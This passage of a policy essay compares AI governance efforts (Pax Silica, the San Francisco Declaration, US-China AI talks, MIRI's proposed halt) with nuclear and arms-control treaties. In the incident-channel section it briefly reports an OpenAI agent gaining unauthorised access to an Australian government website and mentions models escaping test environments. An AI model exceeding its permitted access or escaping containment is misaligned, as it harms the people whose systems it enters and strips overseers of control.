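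India was not a founding member. The American ambassador announced in January 2026 that it would be invited, and it signed on 20 February, the last day of the AI summit in New Delhi. Bhandari describes this as a reversal of the three-tier policy, because the declaration promises "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology and had no licensing requirements attached at that point. He expects India to keep avoiding heavy dependence on the United States, and thinks Washington may have to assure India that it will not arbitrarily withdraw the technology.

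Europe was more hesitant to join. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Euronews report that France was among the strongest critics and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission confirmed that the declaration was a political statement and not legally binding. Like the G7's Climate Club, Pax Silica has gained members while requiring little of them.

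Membership can still be unpopular at home. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

### China's rival organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang warned at the time that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Pax Silica launched five months later, so the proposal cannot have been a response to it. The proposal may have been partly a response to chip controls, which were then almost three years old. China also had its own reasons to seek influence among developing countries, many of which belonged to none of the smaller AI groups.

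China offers cooperation and help with AI capacity and presents its organisation as open to all, while the United States chooses partners for its group, Pax Silica, based on their place in the supply chain and their reliability. A state may want what each of them offers, and Kazakhstan, which has minerals that the American group wants and a long border with China, has joined both. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it among Pax Silica's members in June.

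In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter in which American officials told partners to choose sides. The draft is not settled policy, but such an ultimatum could drive some partners into the Chinese group. Suppose one country gains 5 from the American group and 4 from the Chinese one, while a second gains 4 from the American group and 5 from the Chinese one. Each gains 9 if it can belong to both. If forced to choose, the first country would stay in the American group and lose the 4 it gained from the Chinese one, but the second would switch to the Chinese group. The United States would gain only if it valued the first country's break with China more than the second country's membership. It might do so if it feared that countries in both groups would pass restricted technology to China.

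### The San Francisco Declaration

Some Pax Silica members went further on 15 November 2026, agreeing in the San Francisco Declaration on a common way to identify what they need to protect. Times of Oman describes two categories. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge that could give a hostile state a significant military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power networks and data systems that AI supply chains rely on. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules and proposed five working groups, including one on security.

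Reports disagree on whether nine or ten governments signed. The US State Department named ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten. The count of nine comes from the Financial Times, and EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeats it. The list in 박 (2026), *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, a Korean report on the same story, omits only Singapore. Ten is the better figure because it comes from the government that convened the signing. Reports of "nine partners" are also correct because they exclude the United States.

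Five of the ten signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) would have been in the middle tier under the withdrawn chip rule. Within two years the United States went from planning to ration their chips to asking them to help guard the supply chain. This may be a better way to win their cooperation, but it relies on their enforcement, because chips sold freely to a partner could reach China if the partner does not check who is using them.

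The declaration does much less than the older export-control groups. It has no common control list or binding joint limits on exports to China, according to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission planned to sign soon afterwards, though some EU members worried that Washington's proposed rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. The Dutch signature would matter most because of ASML, but the Netherlands already restricts ASML's exports under its own law.

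Money and enforcement are also uncertain. The State Department has proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo shipments, beginning in Panama, which could in principle make smuggling harder. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money or that the system was running. It found the same uncertainty about a planned $250 million fund for minerals and manufacturing.

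The declaration does not name China, but Beijing responded the next day. A spokesperson called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). Asked whether the declaration would affect the coming summit, she said only that the two sides were in communication. Science and Technology Daily argued more bluntly that if China were excluded, the signatories' companies would lose customers and innovation would slow. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the ministry's reply. China had little reason to cancel, since it had not yet lost anything because of the declaration.

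## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and unequal obligations

China objected to the San Francisco Declaration because it left countries out. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have a different complaint. Nearly every state belongs to it, so any resentment must come from its unequal terms, which let five members keep nuclear weapons and forbid the rest to have any.

Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, counts 190 parties to the treaty. Those who do not accept North Korea's withdrawal count 191. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. Membership is therefore nearly universal, but the treaty is not a universal agreement in the full sense because states do not join on equal terms.

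### The bargain, clause by clause

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has 11 articles, seven of which contain most of the bargain.

| Article | What it says | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| I | Do not give anyone nuclear weapons, or help other states make them | The five nuclear-weapon states |
| II | Do not make or acquire nuclear weapons | Everyone else |
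| III | Accept international inspection of all nuclear material | Everyone else |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those able to should share the technology | All members |
| VI | Negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | All members, but mainly the five |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | Sets the two classes |
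| X | A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | All members |

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested bombs before the treaty's cutoff date. China had first tested one in October 1964. India's 1974 test came seven years after the cutoff, so India could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five can block.

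The two classes also made different kinds of promises. A non-nuclear member must comply from the day it joins, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its compliance. The five must negotiate in good faith, but Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets and provides for no inspections. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive put Articles I and II at the core of the draft treaty, but many non-nuclear states think they signed in exchange for Article VI. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British disarmament think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separate rather than as parts of one exchange.

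### A grievance as old as the treaty

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Another 21 countries abstained, including India, Brazil and Argentina, according to the IAEA. Argentine diplomats called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. France also abstained, although it would have been one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons, and neither France nor China joined until 1992. Several states with active weapons programmes also stayed out, and an account on the history site Bunk describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier".

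India made the case against the treaty's unequal terms most forcefully. After its nuclear tests in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, published the essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states relied on nuclear weapons for their own security and had no principled reason to deny them to India. But he also wrote about threats from China and Pakistan. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test, so it would have had a motive to build a bomb even if the treaty had treated all countries alike.

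Singh wrote three years after the non-nuclear members gave up their best means of pressure. The treaty was to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to renew it. In 1995 they made it permanent without a vote. In return, the five nuclear-armed members promised to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests and to seek a ban on producing material for bombs. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab governments wanted because of Israel's arsenal.

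The non-nuclear states could have refused to renew the treaty until the five nuclear states disarmed further, but most non-nuclear states valued the treaty for keeping their neighbours from getting the bomb. Suppose the treaty was worth 10 to such a state and faster disarmament was worth another 5. Threatening to let the treaty lapse would make sense only if the state was more than two-thirds sure that the five would give in.

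In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and all members agreed on 13 practical steps. Most of the important ones were not carried out. The test-ban treaty has still not taken effect, and talks on bomb material never began. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, which one of the steps was meant to preserve. But the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, so the promise to disarm has been partly kept. Wan notes that reductions have stagnated over the past decade and that all the nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons.

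### Why the review conferences fail

Members review the treaty about every five years and decide by consensus. Only four of the 11 conferences since 1975 have agreed on a full final document, the last of them in 2010. In 2005 the United States would not reaffirm the 13 steps, Egypt resisted moving on without them, and the conference produced nothing of substance. The broken promises contributed a good deal to that failure. The three most recent failures are harder to attribute to resentment among the non-nuclear states.

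| Year | Who could not agree | The immediate dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States blocked the text | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Russia blocked the text | Its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | The United States and Iran | Whether to say that Iran can never acquire nuclear weapons |

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward because he saw that there was no consensus.

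Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over a single regional issue in each of the three failures. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that Iran was the main cause but says another dispute might well have blocked the text anyway. It puts more weight on how the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about almost everything else, had earlier worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm from the draft. By the end, the draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control.

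On both readings, the consensus rule protected the privileged members at least as well as it served the others. The non-nuclear majority won one argument, keeping support for the test-ban treaty in the draft despite American objections, but it could not adopt the draft by outvoting the objectors. Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked Viet's request for agreement on a better review process. A preparatory meeting had already deadlocked over the same reforms in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*.

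A failed conference leaves every duty in the treaty as it was. The next one is in 2031.

### The Prohibition Treaty

Non-nuclear states that were tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all members on the same terms. At the UN, 122 states voted to adopt it in 2017, and it took effect in 2021. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). More than 70 had become full parties by late 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed, nor has any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which all rely on American nuclear protection.

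The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted it by consensus, along with nine decisions. They agreed to set up a way to help victims of nuclear weapons and tests, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Consensus was easier to reach than it had been in May because every nuclear-armed state was absent.

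The Prohibition Treaty is a rival to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its principles, but its members still accept their duties under the older treaty, including inspections. They have created a second forum to express their grievance while keeping the security benefits of the older treaty.

### Does the treaty stop states from seeking the bomb?

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that in 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built a bomb. But Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection, so their restraint cannot be attributed to the treaty alone.

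*Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 13 statistical studies that tried to isolate the treaty's effect. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

The problem is that governments choose whether to join. Suppose there are 100 states and the treaty has no effect. Eighty states have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all of them sign. The other 20 are interested, and half of them sign. Each interested state has a 10 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year.

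| | States | Interested in a bomb | Expected new programmes a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 90 | 10 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Non-members | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Members would look nine times more restrained than non-members, although the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's measurable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with similar non-members and compared their behaviour. The estimated yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. At those rates, about half of the non-members would start a programme within ten years, compared with 11 percent of members.

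This is a large effect, and CSIS considers it the most credible statistical estimate available. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. There have also been few weapons programmes, so reclassifying a few of them could change the results. The treaty probably restrains some members, but how much is uncertain.

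Even a treaty that only sorted states by their intentions could be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that several such agreements together reveal which governments are serious about non-proliferation, and that other states can act on this information.

### Resentful members rarely defect

Fuhrmann and Lupu tested whether the treaty restrains its members, not whether its unequal terms drive them away. If resentment of those terms led members to defect, the loudest critics should be among the most likely to seek a bomb. After the 2026 conference, Ireland complained on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. The coalition's other members are Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. There is no good evidence that any of the six has tried to build a nuclear weapon since joining the treaty. The treaty members that did pursue one,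 such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea, had enemies to deter or regional ambitions.

Scheinman (2021) describes a long-running argument over whether more disarmament would increase support for non-proliferation. Supporters of arms control generally expect that it would, while others doubt that governments consider US-Russian agreements when deciding about their own weapons. The record since the 1980s gives the doubters some support, since North Korea's nuclear programme went ahead even though the superpowers dismantled tens of thousands of warheads. But the link might be stronger for smaller decisions, such as whether to accept more inspections.

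Four countries provide harder tests:

- *North Korea* is the only state that has left. It joined in 1985, and inspectors caught it misreporting its plutonium in 1992. In 1993 it gave the required three months' notice, then suspended its withdrawal with one day to go. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only that one remaining day. It tested a bomb in 2006. Its stated reason was American hostility, and its programme was already under way while it was a member, so the two classes of membership explain little.
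- *Iran* has stayed in, though it hid an enrichment plant until 2002 and insists that Article IV gives it the right to enrich uranium. *One Year In*, a review of Trump's nuclear record, says that the strikes of June 2025 made it nearly impossible for inspectors to account fully for Iran's material. Arete News reports that the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge about its enriched uranium. Iran blames the war, while its critics point to its earlier concealment.
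- *South Africa* built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991 with the lower status. The Cuban troops it had feared were leaving Angola, the white government was about to lose power, and the country wanted to end its isolation. Unequal terms did not deter a state that already had the bomb.
- *Ukraine* inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. It joined in 1994 in return for money and for promises to respect its borders in the Budapest Memorandum. Russia, one of the five, then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022. Ukraine has still not left the treaty.

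Attacks by nuclear-armed states on Ukraine and Iran may tempt other governments to seek a bomb. That would be a failure of security, and giving every member equal obligations on paper would not prevent it.

### What the grievance has cost

The treaty's unequal obligations have most clearly harmed inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil refused any new restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel stays outside the treaty.

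These governments may have other motives. Brazil also wants to protect its enrichment technology and the reactor it is developing for a submarine. The four other members of the New Agenda Coalition share its anger over disarmament but have accepted the protocol. Resentment seems to have given a few states a reason, or at least a respectable excuse, to refuse stronger inspections. Most critics accepted the inspections and continued to complain.

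No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly because it divides members into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Egypt's stand helped to ruin the 2005 review conference, but after that the nuclear-weapon states did most of the blocking, including on reforms that the others wanted. Resentful compliance has lasted for more than half a century, which suggests that unequal terms alone do not break an agreement that gives the disadvantaged states something they value. Wan worries about a slower decline, in which no state defects but the treaty becomes irrelevant.

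### The nuclear comparison in AI

Advocates of international AI rules often start from the nuclear example. Guterres has proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors among the strongest precedents for binding limits on computing power. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* makes the more modest claim that the treaty helped stigmatize nuclear weapons and that a global framework might do the same for dangerous AI.

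Others reject the comparison. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, said it was distorting the debate about regulation, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that it is misdirecting policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry.

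Limits on nuclear weapons are also easier to verify than limits on AI would be. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that figure does not shrink quickly, whereas the computing power needed to train a given AI model may fall by five-sixths every year. Inspectors can measure plutonium and count fuel rods, and a stolen rod cannot be copied as a stolen AI model can. Even so, *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that detecting secret programmes in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It adds that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from punishment, which would be a problem for any AI treaty that relied on the Council to restrain the United States or China.

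The political conditions for an AI agreement may differ too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that the nuclear treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China do not yet share such a view of AI. The same review warns that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear treaty did. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, asks whether the global South will own AI or rent it. Article IV is not an encouraging precedent, because the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group later decided among themselves which countries could buy which nuclear technology.

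MIRI's proposed halt would avoid the worst of the two-class problem. *The Coalition* (2025) contrasts the halt with non-proliferation because it would stop superpowers, as well as everyone else, from developing superintelligence. The paper instead compares it to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Members would still have unequal numbers of chips, but none would be permanently allowed to do what it forbade others to do.

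An AI agreement that copied the nuclear treaty's two classes of states might let any state continue frontier training if it had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations by a certain date. The nuclear treaty's cutoff fell 18 months before it opened for signature, so no government could rush to qualify. An AI agreement with a future cutoff would start a race to meet it. The leading AI states would also have to promise something in return. Because Article VI of the nuclear treaty set no numbers, dates or inspections for disarmament, other governments would have good reason to demand them in an AI agreement.

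Countries that renounced frontier AI would give up more than the treaty's non-nuclear members did. Few countries in 1968 wanted a nuclear weapon, and those that renounced one could still build power stations, export cars and treat cancer with radiation. A country without frontier AI might fall behind in all its industries. The non-nuclear members' patience with the treaty is therefore weak evidence that states would tolerate a similar division over AI.

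## Agreements between the two leading powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began largely as a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts, which other governments then amended. Under some proposals for AI, the United States and China would likewise settle the terms first, and other countries would join later.

The case for starting with only the United States and China is that they have most of the AI capability and each fears the other more than anyone else. Each can offer something the other wants, since a limit on its own training would reassure its rival. Neither could free ride for long, because no third member would keep the agreement going after one of them cheated.

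Suppose each country loses 6 by restraining itself and gains 10 from its rival's restraint. A deal then leaves each better off by 4. But the figure of 10 assumes that all other countries stay far behind. If a third country catches up and each gains only 5 from its rival's restraint, both lose 1 by keeping the deal. They would have to bring in the third country or abandon the deal.

### Three nuclear treaties and their outsiders

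In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. Over the previous five years they had failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests.

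The three founders opened the treaty to all states three days after signing it, and about 125 eventually joined, but France and China never did. Together, those two exploded more than 60 nuclear devices in the atmosphere after 1963, and China continued until 1980. The treaty still prevented a great deal of radioactive fallout, because the founders had exploded more than 400 devices in the atmosphere before it and then stopped. It did less to slow the arms race, since both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, with nearly all of the later ones underground.

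States that joined later did not get an equal say, because any amendment needs the consent of all three founders. In 1991 a group of non-nuclear states forced a conference on extending the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and it failed.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was deeper. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, destroyed almost 2,700 of them and let each other's inspectors watch the destruction. An earlier plan would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia. Japan and China objected, and the final treaty had no such exception, so outsiders can sometimes influence a two-power deal without joining it.

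The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty left China free to build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. In 2007 the two countries invited others to accept the same limits, and none did. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The United States withdrew in 2019, formally because it said a Russian missile violated the treaty, but American officials also complained that China faced no limits. China's absence probably made the United States less willing to save the treaty, though Russia's conduct alone might have ended it.

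New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits. Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. China replied that its arsenal, of about 600 warheads, was far smaller than the other two.

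The war in Ukraine did more than China to undo New START, but China's growing arsenal makes another two-country treaty harder to negotiate. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in China and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### The September agreement on AI

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in the days before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When the visit ended on 25 September, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American wording below comes from ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the White House, and the Chinese wording from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs'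 *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for reporting incidents | They agreed to establish one | They agreed to establish one |

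The two texts differ only slightly. An exchange in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese officials kept using "AI". According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, which is a broader commitment than either text contains.

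Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

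Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The American and Soviet governments agreed on that hotline on 20 June 1963, in a document that specified the cable route and the equipment, and it was working by 30 August, ten weeks later. Ten weeks have now passed since the September agreement, with no public sign that the AI channel is running.

Even a working communication channel helps only if both sides use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may be even less willing to report AI incidents, because warning a rival that a model has escaped its test environment also reveals what the model can do.

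Analysts still saw some value in the September steps. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before the summit, advised low expectations but argued that the two countries should start building channels before they needed them.

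### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

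The understanding on military AI is known only from Bessent's account of the 19 November meeting, and he described its scope in two ways. AsiaOne quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own single target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

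China's official account is vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it did not mention military uses. In November 2024, both governments published a narrower commitment by Xi and President Biden that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding may cover far more weapons, but China has not confirmed it as clearly.

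It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session, and no public report of one had appeared by 5 December. Officials may have talked privately, or may have counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue.

| Arrangement | What was announced | Public evidence by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | An exchange in or by November | Talks before the September summit, but no reported November session |
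| Incident channel | A direct way to send warnings | None that it is operating |
| Comparing tests of new models | Expected by the United States | No reported exchange |
| Human control of military AI | Agreed, according to the United States | No joint text and no way to check compliance |

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have not agreed to limit any model. They remain rivals, and the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

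### MIRI's two-member council

MIRI's proposed halt on superintelligence would require far more of both countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times the permitted number of operations to train.

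Members would also have to put any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

Better algorithms would shrink that margin. If efficiency tripled each year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, then in three years 16 hidden chips could take 67 days to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. This is their main reason for also proposing to restrict research that would make training more efficient. They think interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce this restriction, because at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

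Members would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, power consumption, informants and intelligence agencies. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, in their view, because each power would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later reduce the number of inspections.

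Under the proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could admit other states with great power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands and South Korea might qualify because of their chip industries, although no other state is guaranteed a seat.

Countries that joined without a seat would be safer from a superintelligence built elsewhere and could use the coalition's AI infrastructure. In return, they would give up large training runs and some research, and would have no vote on how strict the limits were. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

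They give two reasons for having so few decision-makers. The first is that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, so its structure should reflect their power. The second is that an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. The second reason is stronger for AI than for most subjects, because the training limits might need lowering every year. But a two-member council has nobody to break a tie. If both members had to agree, either could block action against itself, as the founders of the test ban could block amendments.

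Scher and colleagues do not think two countries would be enough for long. They estimate that a pause by both, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A two-power AI deal might therefore have much less time to bring in others than the INF Treaty did, since China took decades to build the missiles that made that treaty look one-sided. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all states, which is plausible but untested.

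Getting the first two to sign is harder. MIRI's examples of wartime alliances between rivals include China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But such alliances last only as long as the threat does, and both sides have to recognize the threat. Trump has called fears of extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence. The incident channel could be one such step if it starts to operate.

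### Complaints from states left out

Some European governments had wanted the September summit to go further. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed pacing on 16 September, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) complained that none of this affected Trump and Xi, and warned of a future in which the two powers manage incidents between themselves, each leads its own club, and Brussels regulates products that Europe does not make. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) complained more broadly that other countries have little say in how companies build and test AI.

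In October Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Governments that want the two countries to cooperate may still object to them drafting rules for everyone else.

Other countries also have a practical reason to join the incident channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia unless one of them chose to pass the message on. Adding countries to a warning system would be fairly easy, because sending a warning to Australia as well as China makes it no less useful to either.

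Defenders of a two-power deal reply that no limit on frontier AI will bind the leading companies unless Washington and Beijing accept it. García Herrero largely concedes this when she writes that "rules without leverage are not governance". This is a good reason for the two governments to negotiate limits on their own companies first, but a weaker reason to exclude other countries from the drafting. If a pause by two countries would last only a couple of years, they would soon need the consent of other states that could train frontier models, and of the governments whose companies make the chips.

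## Treaties made without the strongest states

In 1997 and again in 2008, most of the world's governments banned a type of weapon without the great powers. Both times they had first tried to negotiate through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons that cause needless suffering or kill indiscriminately. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia and China, and they decide by consensus.

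### Landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996, after long talks, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to tighter limits on anti-personnel mines, such as making them detectable, but not to a ban. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return within 14 months to sign a treaty banning the mines. Negotiators settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, where its war plans relied on mines. The other states refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December without the United States.

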